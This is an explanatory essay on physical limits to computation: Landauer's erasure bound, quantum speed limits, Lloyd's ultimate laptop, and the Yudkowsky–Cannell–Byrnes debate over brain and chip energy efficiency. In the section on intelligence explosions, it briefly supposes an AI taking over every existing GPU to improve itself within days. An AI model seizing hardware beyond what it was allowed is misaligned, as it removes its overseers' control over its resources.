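# Physical limits on the speed, energy use and accuracy of machine reasoning

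## Energy, entropy and what counts as a physical limit on computing

The thermodynamics of computation is the study of how much energy a device must use, and how much heat it must release, to process information. Chattopadhyay, Misra and colleagues (2025), in *Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation*, trace the field's founding question, whether a computer running at a given temperature must give off any heat, to lectures that the mathematician John von Neumann gave in 1948. Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, answered in 1961 that a machine must release a small, calculable amount of heat whenever it discards information. Other physicists have since worked out how much additional energy speed and accuracy require, and have described computers that would discard almost no information.

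These limits matter for artificial intelligence because a language model produces an answer by doing a very large amount of arithmetic on electronic chips. If each operation requires a minimum amount of energy, a given supply of power can support only so much reasoning. If that minimum rises with speed or reliability, fast or dependable answers require more energy. People disagree about how tightly these energy requirements constrain machines, and much of the disagreement comes from using "limit" in different senses.

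### Thermal energy and the counting of states

In anything warmer than absolute zero, atoms collide and exchange energy at random. The typical amount exchanged is kT, where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin) and T is the absolute temperature. At 300 K, the temperature of a warm room, kT is about 4.1 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Physicists often give such small energies in electronvolts (eV). One eV is 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules, the energy an electron gains in crossing a potential difference of one volt, so kT at 300 K is about 0.026 eV.

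The chance that a small part of a system has energy E above its usual level falls off as e^(−E/kT), so large fluctuations are rare. Fluctuations of 1 kT happen constantly, but the factor is about one in 22,000 at 10 kT and about one in 2 × 10¹⁷ at 40 kT. A memory cell that relies on a barrier of only a few kT will therefore flip by itself.

Entropy measures how many microscopic arrangements fit what an observer knows about a system. A microstate is a complete specification, down to the last particle. If W microstates fit the description and all are equally likely, the entropy is

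S = k ln W.

The logarithm makes entropies add when the numbers of possibilities multiply. One die has 6 outcomes and two dice have 36, and ln 36 is twice ln 6. When the microstates have unequal probabilities p, the formula becomes S = −k Σ p ln p. Apart from the constant k and the base of the logarithm, this is the measure of information that Claude Shannon introduced in 1948 for telephone and radio signals. One bit equals k ln 2 of entropy. Frank (2019), in *Physical Foundations of Landauer's Principle*, holds that Shannon's measure and physical entropy are the same quantity. Michael Frank, then at Sandia National Laboratories, is a leading advocate of computers that recycle their energy. The online essay *Deconfusing Landauer's Principle* treats this equivalence more cautiously. Physicists have long argued over how to define entropy for systems out of equilibrium. A working memory cell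 is such a system because it stays in one state, though it would move between both if left long enough.

The difficulty goes away if we split the cell's entropy into two parts. A logical state such as "1" is a coarse description that covers an astronomical number of microstates, which the circuit treats alike. Frank writes the total entropy as the entropy of the logical state plus the entropy that would remain if one knew the logical state. A computer can move entropy from the first part to the second, but it cannot reduce the total.

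The reason is that, under the laws of motion, two different microstates never evolve into the same one. Suppose a memory cell has eight microstates, four that count as 0 and four that count as 1, and an operation sets the cell to 1 whatever it held before. The eight starting points must lead to eight different endings, but only four of the cell's microstates count as 1. The surroundings must therefore end up in one of two different conditions, depending on what the cell used to hold. Merging two logical states into one thus moves a record of the difference from the memory into the environment, where it is soon scrambled beyond recovery.

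Landauer, in *Irreversibility and Heat Generation in the Computing Process*, reached the same conclusion by considering a particle in a valley with two dips, one standing for 0 and the other for 1. An operator who knows where the particle is can bring it to the 1 side without any net use of energy, by pushing it over the hump if necessary and recovering the energy on the way down. But that takes a different routine for each starting position, and a computer normally applies the same push whatever the data. If a single frictionless push could bring the particle to rest at 1 from either side, the same motion run backwards would have one starting point and two outcomes, which the laws of mechanics rule out. Resetting the particle with a single push therefore requires friction, which produces heat.

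### The price of erasing a bit

How much heat follows from the second law of thermodynamics, which says that total entropy never falls.

1. Before the reset, the bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. If each value covers W microstates, the cell's entropy is k ln 2W.
2. After the reset the bit is certainly 1, and the entropy is k ln W. It has dropped by k ln 2.
3. Total entropy cannot fall, so the surroundings must gain at least k ln 2.
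4. Heat Q flowing into surroundings at temperature T raises their entropy by Q/T. Hence Q ≥ kT ln 2.

Erasing one bit of information releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature of the surroundings that absorb the heat. This minimum is called the Landauer bound. At 300 K it is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules, or 0.018 eV, and experiments with a single bead in a laser trap have come close to it. Refrigerating the chip does not lower the minimum total energy, because the refrigerator must do work to move the entropy into a room at 300 K.

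Landauer's bound applies to the average over many erasures, and it is lower if the bit is partly predictable. A bit that is 0 nine times in ten has 0.47 bits of entropy, and a reset designed for those odds could in principle dissipate as little as 0.47 kT ln 2.

A program's input fixes every later bit, so to anyone who knows the input, those bits have no entropy to expel. Orly Shenker has argued on these grounds that deterministic computers are not subject to Landauer's bound. Bennett (2011) replies in *Notes on Landauer's Principle, Reversible Computation, and Maxwell's Demon* that the reset mechanism makes no use of this knowledge. A device that can reset either value of a bit to the same state first lets the bit spread over both values, as a gas expands into an empty chamber, and then compresses it back into one. The expansion does no useful work, and the compression takes kT ln 2 of work.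 Bennett's reply seems right. Erasing a truly random bit only moves entropy from the memory to the environment, and a careful operator could in principle move it back. Erasing a computed bit permanently raises total entropy by k ln 2, because the bit's correlation with the data it was computed from is lost in the heat.

Physicists call this rise in the total entropy of a system and its surroundings entropy production. The corresponding energy, which has turned into heat and can no longer be recovered as work, is called dissipation. Wolpert, Korbel and colleagues (2024), in *Is stochastic thermodynamics the key to understanding the energy costs of computation?*, state the modern version of the bound in these terms. If the heat flowing into each part of the surroundings is divided by that part's temperature, the sum over all parts must at least equal the entropy the computer has lost. Any excess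 is entropy production, and a machine that has to finish on time always produces some.

Two objections to Landauer's principle leave the figure for a real chip unchanged. Oriols and Nikolić (2020), in *Limits, applicability and generalizations of the Landauer's erasure principle*, point out that the entropy cost becomes a heat cost only if the environment settles into thermal equilibrium; entropy could also leave as some other kind of disorder. A processor has no such outlet on any useful scale. *Generalized Reversible Computing* (2018) notes that a processor would overheat if entropy kept building up inside it, so it sheds the entropy as heat. The philosophers John Earman and John Norton object that the principle adds nothing to the second law, which Bennett considers the best of the objections. The limit on computing still holds, because erasing bits with less energy would violate the second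 law.

A computer that adds two n-bit numbers, keeps only an n-bit sum and discards the inputs loses information. Sums too big for n bits wrap round, so when n = 2, 3 + 1 gives 0. Each 2-bit number runs from 0 to 3, which gives sixteen possible pairs and four possible sums, with exactly four pairs leading to each sum. A result of 3, for example, could have come from 0 + 3, 1 + 2, 2 + 1 or 3 + 0, and the two bits needed to tell which are lost. In general, 2ⁿ pairs lead to each sum. If all inputs are equally likely, the operation therefore loses n bits and must release at least n kT ln 2 of heat, the minimum given in another online essay, *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*. For 32-bit numbers at 300 K, that is 9.2 × 10⁻²⁰ joules, or about 0.57 eV.

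If the machine writes the sum over the second number but keeps the first, subtraction recovers the second number. No information is lost, so the minimum drops to zero. An operation whose input can be worked out from its output is called logically reversible. This example does not show whether a whole computer can be built from such operations. The adders in present machines lose more than n bits because they consist of small gates that each discard information. An AND gate outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1, so a 0 could have come from three different pairs of inputs. With random inputs, the gate loses about 1.2 bits per operation on average.

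### Holding a bit and losing it

Those gates consist of transistors, which are switches controlled by voltage. The voltage raises or lowers an energy barrier to block or admit current. Almost all present processors use CMOS, a technology that pairs two complementary types of transistor so that each gate connects its output either to the supply voltage or to ground. Metal wires carry one gate's output to the next gate's input. Each wire stores charge, which the circuit must supply or drain whenever the signal changes.

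A chip's clock rate is the number of times per second that its circuits step forward together, typically a few billion. A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers that are each stored as a string of digits and an exponent. Numerical precision is the number of bits used to store each number. Scientific simulations commonly use 64 bits, while AI chips often use 8 or fewer. Low-precision arithmetic uses less circuitry and less energy, so a figure in FLOP per joule is hard to interpret without the number of bits. The supercomputer Frontier performed about 52 billion 64-bit FLOP per joule in 2022.

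Present circuits clear a 1 by connecting the wire to ground, which drains the charge and turns all of its energy into heat. This makes it easy to confuse the energy lost as heat with bit energy, the energy needed to represent a bit and hold it steady against thermal noise. *Approaching the Physical Limits of Computing* (Frank, 2005) derives the minimum bit energy from the exponential law above. For an error probability p, the right and wrong states must differ in energy by at least kT ln(1/p). One error in 10¹⁷ requires about 39 kT, or 1 eV at room temperature, and one in 10⁴⁰ requires 92 kT. Each tenfold reduction in error probability adds only 2.3 kT, but 1 eV is still more than fifty times the Landauer bound.

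Dissipation is the part of that energy the machine loses. Landauer noted in 1961 that a signal needs energy of order kT to stand out from the noise, but that this does not imply the signal must lose that energy. Frank (2006) likewise warns in *The Reversible Computing Question* that "involved" does not necessarily mean "dissipated". A circuit can lower a wire's voltage gradually by keeping it connected to a source whose voltage falls at the same pace. If a charge Q leaves through a resistance R over a time t, the loss is Q²R/t, so doubling the time halves the heat. Frank compares this with a hybrid car, which returns energy to the battery when the driver brakes. In practice, leakage and the demand for speed limit these savings, but no physical law requires the circuit to lose the full bit energy.

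### Three kinds of limit

Some limits on computing, such as the Landauer bound on erasing information, are laws of physics that hold for any device, whatever its material or budget. These limits are well established, but current hardware is usually far from reaching them. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) describes Landauer-scale limits as "conceptual yardsticks far beyond current hardware".

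Other limits are specific to a single technology. Frank and Edwards (2023), in *Limits of CMOS and Prospects for Adiabatic/Reversible CMOS*, cite an industry roadmap in which the energy of a typical CMOS logic signal stops falling around 2030, at about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ joules, some 70,000 times the Landauer bound. Thermal noise ultimately stops the fall, but the figure also depends on how many electrons a CMOS signal uses and on the wires and neighbouring gates it has to drive, so a different device would have a different floor. *The World Model Planning Accelerator (WMPA)* (2026), a design for a robot-control chip, separates the general floor from the device-dependent one. The first comes from the information that each step overwrites, and it vanishes if the step preserves everything. The second comes from charging and discharging the gates, and the paper treats it as the more realistic baseline.

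| Energy at 300 K | Joules | eV | Multiples of kT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landauer bound, one bit | 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ | 0.018 | 0.69 |
| Thermal energy, kT | 4.1 × 10⁻²¹ | 0.026 | 1 |
| Bit energy for one error in 10¹⁷ | 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 1 | 39 |
| CMOS logic signal, roadmap floor | 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 1,250 | 48,000 |

Other limits come from engineering and budgets, and depend on what a company can cool, manufacture, power or pay for. Intel cancelled a 4 GHz processor in 2004 because it ran too hot for any convenient cooling system (Markov, 2014, *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation*). No law of nature ruled out the chip, but clock rates have risen little since.

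Arguments about computing often shift from one kind of limit to another. Markov gives an example from chip printing. By the usual diffraction formula, lasers with a wavelength of 193 nanometres should not have been able to print features much smaller than 70 nanometres. Manufacturers distorted the masks to compensate for the blur and used the same lasers for chip generations labelled 45 down to 22 nanometres. The formula was sound but did not account for this technique. Markov finds that engineers often get around engineering limits, while limits derived from first principles are usually too loose to matter. Estimates based on fundamental physics suggested that transistors could keep shrinking steadily for another 150 to 600 years, while industry forecasters, who had to consider costs, predicted 10 to 20.

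The same confusion arises with energy. It is a law of physics that a reliable bit needs about 1 eV, while the claim that every operation wastes about 1 eV describes machines that discard their signal energy. Jacob Cannell, who has written at length on the brain's efficiency, conceded in the discussion under *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* that he should say "limits for conventional computation" when he means the limits of such machines. Each limit below belongs to one of these three kinds, and disputes over a limit often depend on which kind it is.

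There are four competing views on how far physics limits computing. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, has estimated that the human brain is about a million times less energy-efficient than thermodynamics allows, which would leave machines a great deal of room to improve. Cannell holds that conventional hardware, including the brain, already uses close to the minimum energy possible for machines of its type. A third view is that the energy needed to move data and the financial cost of computing stop progress well before fundamental physical limits do. Wolpert and colleagues argue that the Landauer bound is of little use for understanding real computers, because speed and other working constraints unavoidably add to energy use. The four views differ on whether a machine must lose the energy that it uses to hold its bits, whether moving a bit requires a minimum amount of energy,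 how much energy speed and accuracy add, and whether reversible computers can work at a useful scale. They also differ on whether any of these limits would affect how fast and how reliably an advanced AI could think.

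## The case that physics leaves enormous room

Yudkowsky's 2021 essay *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* argues against using biological facts, such as the brain's computing power, to predict when artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with the full range of human mental abilities, will arrive. In it, he estimates that brains are "something like half a million times less efficient" than thermodynamics allows at their temperature. Cannell, in *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*, rounds this to six orders of magnitude (a factor of a million) and rejects it.

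Yudkowsky points to how neurons send signals. Thousands of ions cross the membrane in each stretch of nerve fibre, and the cell must pump them back before it can fire again. He contrasts this with ATP synthase, the enzyme that makes the cell's main fuel, which he thinks may be close to 100% efficient. Evolution has had over 1.5 billion years to refine that enzyme, and all metabolism depends on it. General intelligence is far newer, and he sees no reason to expect that evolution has brought it near an optimum.

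Yudkowsky gives no arithmetic for the figure, but it can be checked. The brain runs on about 20 watts, and a half-millionth of that is 40 microwatts. *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* puts the minimum energy for multiplying two 8-bit numbers digitally below 0.32 eV. At 0.32 eV each, 40 microwatts would power about 8 × 10¹⁴ multiplications per second, so Yudkowsky's figure is right if the brain does roughly that much work. His essay also cites two older estimates of the brain's computing power. The gap grows to a factor of about 40 million with the roboticist Hans Moravec's estimate of 10¹³ operations per second, and shrinks to about 20,000 with the futurist Ray Kurzweil's 2 × 10¹⁶. Either leaves a lot of room for improvement, provided that an 8-bit multiplication is reasonably comparable to what a synapse does and that some machine could work near the Landauer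 bound.

Yudkowsky takes this gap as evidence that a mind as capable as a human's could run on less computing power than the brain has. He also argues that the brain may use much of its computing power to compensate for its slow neurons. A typical neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, and neuroscientists' rule of thumb is that any task the brain completes on the timescale of perception takes at most 100 sequential steps. A chip performs billions of sequential steps a second. Using a thousand slow processors cannot speed up a calculation in which each step needs the result of the last, whereas one fast processor can do the work of all thousand by taking their tasks in turn.

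These savings would multiply, because better hardware would use less energy per operation and a better-designed mind would need fewer operations per thought. Yudkowsky expects the brain's "software" to be less than 1% efficient, even before counting its handicaps in speed and precision. If he is right on both counts, a machine using as much power as the brain could think far better than any human, and physics would not limit AI to near the human level.

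### How fast a given amount of energy can compute

The Landauer bound does not apply to logically reversible steps, so the outermost limits on computing must come from elsewhere. One of them is a limit on speed from quantum mechanics.

A quantum system can be in a blend of states with different energies. Each part of the blend oscillates at a frequency equal to its energy divided by Planck's constant, h (6.6 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds). An observer can tell two states apart with certainty only if they are orthogonal, meaning their overlap is zero. A bit that flips from 0 to 1 must therefore reach an orthogonal state, which happens when the parts of the blend have drifted far enough out of step to cancel. Parts with less energy oscillate more slowly, so the flip takes longer.

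Physicists had known since 1945 that this takes at least h/4ΔE, where ΔE is the spread of energies in the blend. That left a gap, because a system with little energy on average can still have a very large spread. Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin, in *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution* (1998), closed the gap by proving that the time t also obeys

t ≥ h/4E,

where E is the system's average energy above its lowest possible level. The proof is short. Let the blend contain energies Eₙ with probabilities pₙ, and write ħ for h/2π. The overlap with the starting state is zero only when the averages of cos(Eₙt/ħ) and sin(Eₙt/ħ) are both zero. For any x ≥ 0, cos x is at least 1 − (2/π)(x + sin x). Averaging both sides over the blend gives 0 ≥ 1 − 4Et/h, which rearranges to the theorem.

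A system in an equal blend of energy 0 and energy 2E flips in exactly h/4E and then flips back. Levitin and Toffoli (2009), in *The fundamental limit on the rate of quantum dynamics*, showed that this is essentially the only state that reaches the limit exactly. A system that runs through a long series of different states, as a computer does, needs at least h/2E per step, twice as long. Adding one joule to a computer can therefore raise its speed by at most about 3 × 10³³ operations per second.

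The energy in the theorem is energy the machine contains while it works, and none of it has to become heat. The theorem also allows a bit with 1 eV of energy to flip in about a femtosecond (10⁻¹⁵ seconds), some 300,000 times faster than the clock of a present-day 3 GHz processor.

### Lloyd's one-kilogram computer

Seth Lloyd, in *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000), applied the theorem to a one-kilogram, one-litre computer he called the "ultimate laptop". A kilogram contains 9.0 × 10¹⁶ joules by E = mc², and dividing four times that energy by h gives 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second. Reilly and Lloyd, in *Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers* (2025), estimate that all the world's electronic computers together perform about 10²¹ operations per second.

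The total number of operations per second does not depend on how the designer arranges the machine. Splitting the energy among a thousand times as many logic gates makes each gate a thousand times slower. Lloyd also calculated the machine's memory, about 2 × 10³¹ bits, by counting the states available to a kilogram of energy in a litre of space. Each bit could flip about 10¹⁹ times a second. Because a bit would flip billions of times while a light signal crossed the machine, the computer would have to do most of its work in parallel.

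Lloyd assumed that the computer uses all of its rest energy, the energy in its mass, for logic. The matter would have to turn into radiation at about 600 million kelvin, and he compared the resulting memory to a thermonuclear explosion. He also assumed complete control over the radiation and near-perfect insulation from its surroundings.

Heat is also a problem. A perfectly reversible computer would release none, but any real computer makes errors, and correcting them means expelling the unwanted information. Lloyd assumed that the laptop expels it as radiation. Its surface is so small that it would overheat unless it made fewer than one error in ten billion operations. Even then it would take in and give off 4 × 10²⁶ watts, slightly more than the Sun's output, and an amount of energy equal to its entire rest energy would pass through it in less than a nanosecond. Lloyd concluded that such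 a machine would need to run below the maximum speed that physics allows.

His more modest design uses ordinary matter. A kilogram contains about 10²⁵ atomic nuclei. If most of them stored one bit each, and the forces between nuclei and electrons performed the logic, the machine could reach about 10⁴⁰ operations per second. Getting data in and out would still be slow. At 10¹² bits per second, reading out a memory of only 10²³ bits once would take thousands of years.

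Lloyd pointed out that small quantum computers already flip their qubits, or quantum bits, as fast as the theorem permits, if one counts only the energy of the interaction that does the flipping. *Energy Inference of Black-Box Quantum Computers Using Quantum Speed Limit* (2025) gives a similar result for IBM's processor ibm_torino, where the energy inferred from the speed limit was of the same order as the energies that typically drive such circuits. These machines are still much slower than Lloyd's laptop because each operation involves so little energy. Ordinary electronics falls far short even of this standard because, as Reilly and Lloyd note, each logic gate moves millions of electrons.

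### Why the theorem does not cap clock speed

Lloyd's figure assumes that each logical operation takes the computer to a new distinguishable state. Stephen Jordan's *Fast quantum computation at arbitrarily low energy* (2017) showed that this is not necessary by describing a quantum computer that performs any number of operations while passing through only about three fully distinguishable states.

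Jordan started from Richard Feynman's scheme, in which a marker moves along a line of clock positions. Each hop forward performs the next operation and each hop back undoes it, so the marker's position records how far the computation has got. A quantum marker can be a wave packet spread over many positions at once, and Jordan made the packet about as wide as the whole computation is long. He then added a stretch of idle steps to each end of the line. The packet starts inside the first stretch, before the computation begins, and ends inside the last, after it has finished. Because the packet is so wide, it still overlaps its old position almost entirely after moving one step. It has to travel roughly its own width before it reaches an orthogonal state, and by then the machine has performed about G operations.

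A wide packet also has a narrow spread of energies, much as a long musical note has a more definite pitch than a click. In one version of the design, the clock speed stays constant while the energy spread shrinks as 1/G, so a computation a million times longer runs at the same rate with a millionth of the spread. The average energy, however, stays well above the lowest level. In a second version, the clock speed falls as 1/G, but the average energy and the spread both fall as 1/G², so the speed per unit of energy grows without limit.

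Such a narrow spread of energy makes the timing of every operation very uncertain, but in Jordan's design all the timings shift together, so the operations still happen in the right order. In his worked example, with 2G idle steps at each end, a final measurement yields the completed answer with a probability of at least 88%.

The Margolus–Levitin theorem still holds, but it does not imply a maximum clock speed, so 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second is not a strict limit for a one-kilogram computer. Jordan still thinks it unlikely that physics permits unlimited speed. His basic design needs roughly one extra qubit for every operation, and raising the clock speed without limit at a fixed energy would require ever stronger forces between qubits. Nobody knows whether a design with forces of limited strength could achieve this, or whether such a machine could tolerate noise and imperfect parts.

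Jordan suggests that how densely qubits can be packed and how fast signals can travel would set a firmer limit. If neighbouring qubits were as close as atoms in a solid, about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ metres apart, light would take about 7 × 10⁻¹⁹ seconds to pass between them. That would allow at most around 10¹⁸ sequential operations per second, which is still hundreds of millions of times faster than a present-day processor clock.

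### From a distant limit to a working machine

A high physical limit is weak evidence about what anyone can build. Lloyd warns that "there is no guarantee that these limits will ever be attained". *Quantum Frequential Computing* (2024), a theoretical study of how quantum control could speed up computers, contains the same warning about quantum speed limits in general. A useful computer has to apply the right operation to the right data at the right moment, which takes far more structure than merely passing through a series of distinguishable states.

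Heat leaves much less room. If Lloyd's kilogram of ordinary matter erased one bit per operation at the Landauer bound at 300 K, its 10⁴⁰ operations per second would release about 3 × 10¹⁹ watts, more than a hundred times the sunlight that reaches the Earth. A machine limited to one kilowatt could erase only about 3 × 10²³ bits per second.

| Machine | Operations per second |
|---|---|
| All electronic computers (Reilly and Lloyd) | 10²¹ |
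| One kilowatt, erasing one bit per operation at the Landauer bound | 3 × 10²³ |
| One kilogram of ordinary matter (Lloyd) | 10⁴⁰ |
| One kilogram, all rest energy used (Lloyd) | 5 × 10⁵⁰ |

Only machines that erase almost no information can cross the enormous gap between the second row and the third, so most of the room in Lloyd's calculation depends on whether reversible computing can work. Yudkowsky's factor of half a million doesn't depend on Lloyd's limits, because he measures it against a thermodynamic limit.

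Errors would also make reversible machines use energy. Reilly and Lloyd calculate that an error probability of ε per step adds entropy of roughly ε log(1/ε) at every step, which the machine must expel, so its energy use grows with the length of the computation. At 300 K, Lloyd's kilogram of ordinary matter would have to shed about 100 gigawatts with one error in 10¹⁰ operations, or about 17 kilowatts with one in 10¹⁷. Larger computers are also harder to cool. *Engines of Parsimony* (2020), a study of how these limits change as a computer grows, finds that the quantum limit on speed rises with volume, but that even reversible operations generate some heat. That heat has to leave through the surface, and doubling every dimension of a computer multiplies its volume by eight but its surface area by only four.

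The physicist Dan Roberts, in *Black Holes and the Intelligence Explosion*, gives another reason not to rely on ultimate limits. He estimates that it would take about 10³⁷ AI servers to collapse into a black hole under their own gravity. He thinks a limit this remote matters to people who imagine AI as an all-powerful god, but probably not to those who regard it as a technology.

Those who believe there is plenty of room reply that machines need not approach these limits to greatly outdo the brain. They argue that anyone who claims machines cannot do so has to rule out every possible way. *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* makes this argument about the energy needed to move data. A hard drive drifting through space carries its contents any distance without using energy, and the energy used to set it moving is recoverable when it stops. Optical links and superconducting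 wires are two known ways of moving signals with little loss. Anyone who calls both impractical is betting that no future inventor will improve them or find a third. In the discussion under the essay, one commenter summarizes the position as "It only takes one loophole", and another lists possible loopholes, including more chips, reversible computing, optical connections and large masses of living neural tissue grown for computing.

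This reply is effective against a claim of impossibility. It is weaker against Cannell's narrower claim about conventional machines in the near future, because a list of possible routes does not show that any of them will be ready soon. A longer list adds little if the routes share a weakness. Reversible and superconducting computers, for example, would both need a new manufacturing industry. The main argument of Yudkowsky's essay is that comparisons with the brain cannot predict when AGI will arrive, and he does not derive a date from the brain's inefficiency. He says it would be absurd to expect AGI as soon as engineers can supply a computer with the brain's 20 watts.

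## The case that conventional hardware is close to its floor

Cannell's claim covers only the kind of machine that people already know how to build. In his essay *Brain Efficiency*, he calculates the minimum energy each part of such a machine needs and adds up the results. He concludes that the human brain uses about ten times the minimum energy possible for its size. He estimates that a graphics processing unit (GPU), the type of chip that runs most AI, uses ten to a hundred times its minimum. If he is right, conventional hardware has little room to improve.

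### How Cannell builds up the floor

The argument starts from the bit energy, which is about 1 eV for a reliable switch and roughly 0.1 eV for one that errs about one time in a hundred. Cannell assumes that the machine loses all of this energy at every switch, as present circuits do, though his critics deny that it has to. One of his footnotes gives a 1 eV switch an error rate of one in 10²⁵, but the exponential law gives about one in 10¹⁷, which would mean dozens of errors a second in a large GPU instead of the two a month he expects. Reaching one in 10²⁵ takes about 1.5 eV, so the mistake weakens his argument only slightly.

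Cannell models a wire, or interconnect, as a row of tiles about one nanometre long, and assumes that a bit loses one bit energy for each tile it crosses. The tile length is the quantum wavelength of an electron with 1 eV of energy, which he treats as the smallest space in which an electron can represent a bit. A millimetre contains a million tiles, so at 1 eV per tile a bit loses 160 femtojoules (fJ, 10⁻¹⁵ joules) per millimetre, which Cannell rounds to 100 fJ. His low estimate is 10 fJ, for signals of about 0.1 eV per tile with complex error correction. The wires in real chips use about this much energy, which he considers strong support for the model.

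The last part is multiplication. A synapse, the junction between two neurons, scales an incoming signal by a stored strength, and Cannell treats this as an analog multiplication, in which a physical quantity such as a number of ions stands for the result. Random variation in that number limits the precision. If N carriers each go wrong with probability α, the count conveys about

log₂ N − ½ log₂(2πe N α(1 − α)) bits.

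At the brain's working voltage of about 0.07 volts, α is at least 0.06. When α is 0.06, 2πe α(1 − α) is close to 1, so the formula simplifies to ½ log₂ N. Eight bits of precision require 2¹⁶, or about 65,000, carriers, which Cannell rounds up to 100,000. Each additional bit quadruples the number of carriers. At 0.1 eV each, 65,000 carriers use about 6,500 eV.

Cannell's figures imply that the brain has about a million kilometres of nerve fibre carrying ten bits a second, which needs 0.1 to 1 watt. Its synapses perform 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ operations a second and need about the same power, which brings his minimum to about 0.2 to 2 watts. He estimates that the brain actually uses 10 watts, half the usual figure, which is five to fifty times that minimum.

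Cannell's estimate for GPUs is rougher. A GPU of 2021 moved a few hundred electrons each time a transistor switched, although one would be enough in theory, so it used about 100 watts for switching that could have taken 1 watt. But each of those ideal transistors would need perhaps ten tiles of wire, which raises the minimum to around 10 watts. Cannell also cites a 2012 paper by Ralph Cavin and colleagues on how far transistors can shrink. He infers from it that a GPU built at that limit would have a hundred times as many transistors in the same area as in 2021, but only about three times the energy efficiency.

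### Why a nearby floor would slow an intelligence explosion

In an intelligence explosion, an AI improves its own design, the improved version finds further improvements faster, and its abilities soon far exceed human ones. How far this could go depends partly on how much room for improvement is left when AI first matches people. Cannell reasons that if the brain were a million times short of the practical limit, hardware could improve about a millionfold after that point. At the rate of progress when he wrote, this would take perhaps two decades, and AI researchers might do it much faster. If the brain is already close to the limit, little room for improvement will be left once engineers match it.

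A follow-up essay, *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, applies this to the fastest scenario, in which an AI goes from the ability of one person to that of a whole civilization within days or hours. The AI could not get better chips in that time, because a new generation takes months or years to produce. Taking over existing chips would not be enough either. Cannell estimated in 2023 that the world had fewer than a million high-end GPUs, which together could perform about 10²⁶ operations a day. He thought training one human-level system would take 10²⁴ to 10²⁶ operations, and each further step up perhaps ten times as many as the last. An AI using every GPU in the world could then climb at most about three steps in a week.

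Cannell thinks large, sudden gains in software are unlikely because evolution and human researchers, searching separately, both arrived at neural networks. This argument is weaker than his argument about hardware. Neural networks are a broad family of designs, and we can infer little from this convergence about how much better the best of them could be.

In the follow-up essay, Cannell limits his claim to conventional, irreversible computers. He places the brain near their Pareto frontier, where a design can't be improved in one respect without getting worse in another. He accepts that a reversible computer could use far less energy, but expects it to be larger, slower or more fragile, and to arrive after AGI.

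Cannell then considers what Yudkowsky meant by saying that the brain is half a million times less efficient than thermodynamics allows. Ten watts shared among 10¹⁴ synaptic operations a second is about 600,000 eV per operation, and a millionth of that is about 0.6 eV. A conventional machine needs more than that for one reliable bit, and multiplying two numbers takes at least as much energy, so the claim would be wrong if it was about conventional machines. It could be right about reversible machines, but Cannell replies that these are too far off to drive a sudden intelligence explosion. He thinks Yudkowsky meant conventional machines, because Yudkowsky's essay blames the waste on pumping ions, which a reversible machine would not need to do.

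Commenters on *Brain Efficiency* and *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* also objected that an AI need not be efficient to be powerful. A bird may fly further per calorie than an airliner, but the airliner is faster and its fuel is cheap. Cannell estimated that a human-level AI running on GPUs would use about a kilowatt, costing about $2,000 a year in power and cooling. He agreed that energy was probably not a tight economic constraint on early AGI, though he expected it to limit how many such systems the world could run. A minimum energy per operation therefore does not limit how intelligent a single machine can be if its owner can afford the electricity.

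### Whether wires pay by the nanometre

Steven Byrnes, who trained as a physicist, challenged the wire model in *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses* (2023). He starts from the theory that electrical engineers use for every other wire. In that theory, the resistance, capacitance and inductance of each millimetre fully determine how a wire carries signals, so engineers don't need to know the wavelength of the electrons. (Capacitance is the charge it takes to raise the voltage by one volt.)

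Byrnes gives the example of a wire a tenth of a millimetre long. A circuit raises the voltage at one end smoothly over a tenth of a nanosecond. The signal travels at a large fraction of the speed of light and crosses the wire in about a hundredth of that time, so the voltage rises along the whole length together. Landauer's bound applies when a machine overwrites one bit with another. Different parts of this wire never hold different values, so there is nothing to overwrite and no reason for a minimum energy loss at every nanometre.

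Byrnes calls the match between Cannell's model and real chips a coincidence, and shows that the ordinary theory gives the same numbers. Charging a wire of capacitance C to a voltage V and draining it again wastes CV² of energy per change, and a random bit differs from the one before it half the time. He uses a capacitance of about 0.09 picofarads per millimetre, slightly lower than Intel has achieved. The loss is then about 11 fJ per bit per millimetre at 0.5 volts and about 44 fJ at 1 volt. Both fall inside Cannell's range of 10 to 100 fJ, so we can't tell from the match which model is right.

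The two models give different predictions at low voltage. In the ordinary theory, the energy loss falls with the square of the voltage, and a wire can work at a very low voltage. Thermal noise in a typical chip wire is about 0.035 millivolts, so a signal of 0.7 millivolts is twenty times larger than the noise. Chips use about 500 millivolts because transistors need that much to switch reliably, and designers run the wires at the same voltage as the transistors. This is about 700 times the 0.7-millivolt signal, so lowering the wire voltage to that level could cut the loss by a factor of about half a million, which Byrnes rounds to six orders of magnitude.

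Measurements on real chips favour the ordinary theory. *A 6.5-to-23.3fJ/b/mm Balanced Charge-Recycling Bus* (2016) describes an experimental NVIDIA design that stacks two sets of wires between the supply voltage and ground, so that each set swings through only half the voltage. The energy saving over normal wires is quadratic, as the theory predicts, and the lowest energy figure is below the low end of Cannell's range.

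*A 95fJ/b current-mode transceiver for 10mm on-chip interconnect* (2013) describes a link that is harder to reconcile with Cannell's tile model. The link used 9.5 fJ per bit per millimetre and made fewer than one error in 10¹² bits. By the exponential law, an error rate that low takes about 0.7 eV. If every nanometre needed that much energy, the link would have used about 110 fJ per bit per millimetre, over ten times what it did. In Cannell's model, the link could use only 10 fJ if each tile used about 0.1 eV, and at that energy roughly one tile in a hundred would corrupt the bit. A strip of metal has no circuitry to correct those errors every hundred nanometres.

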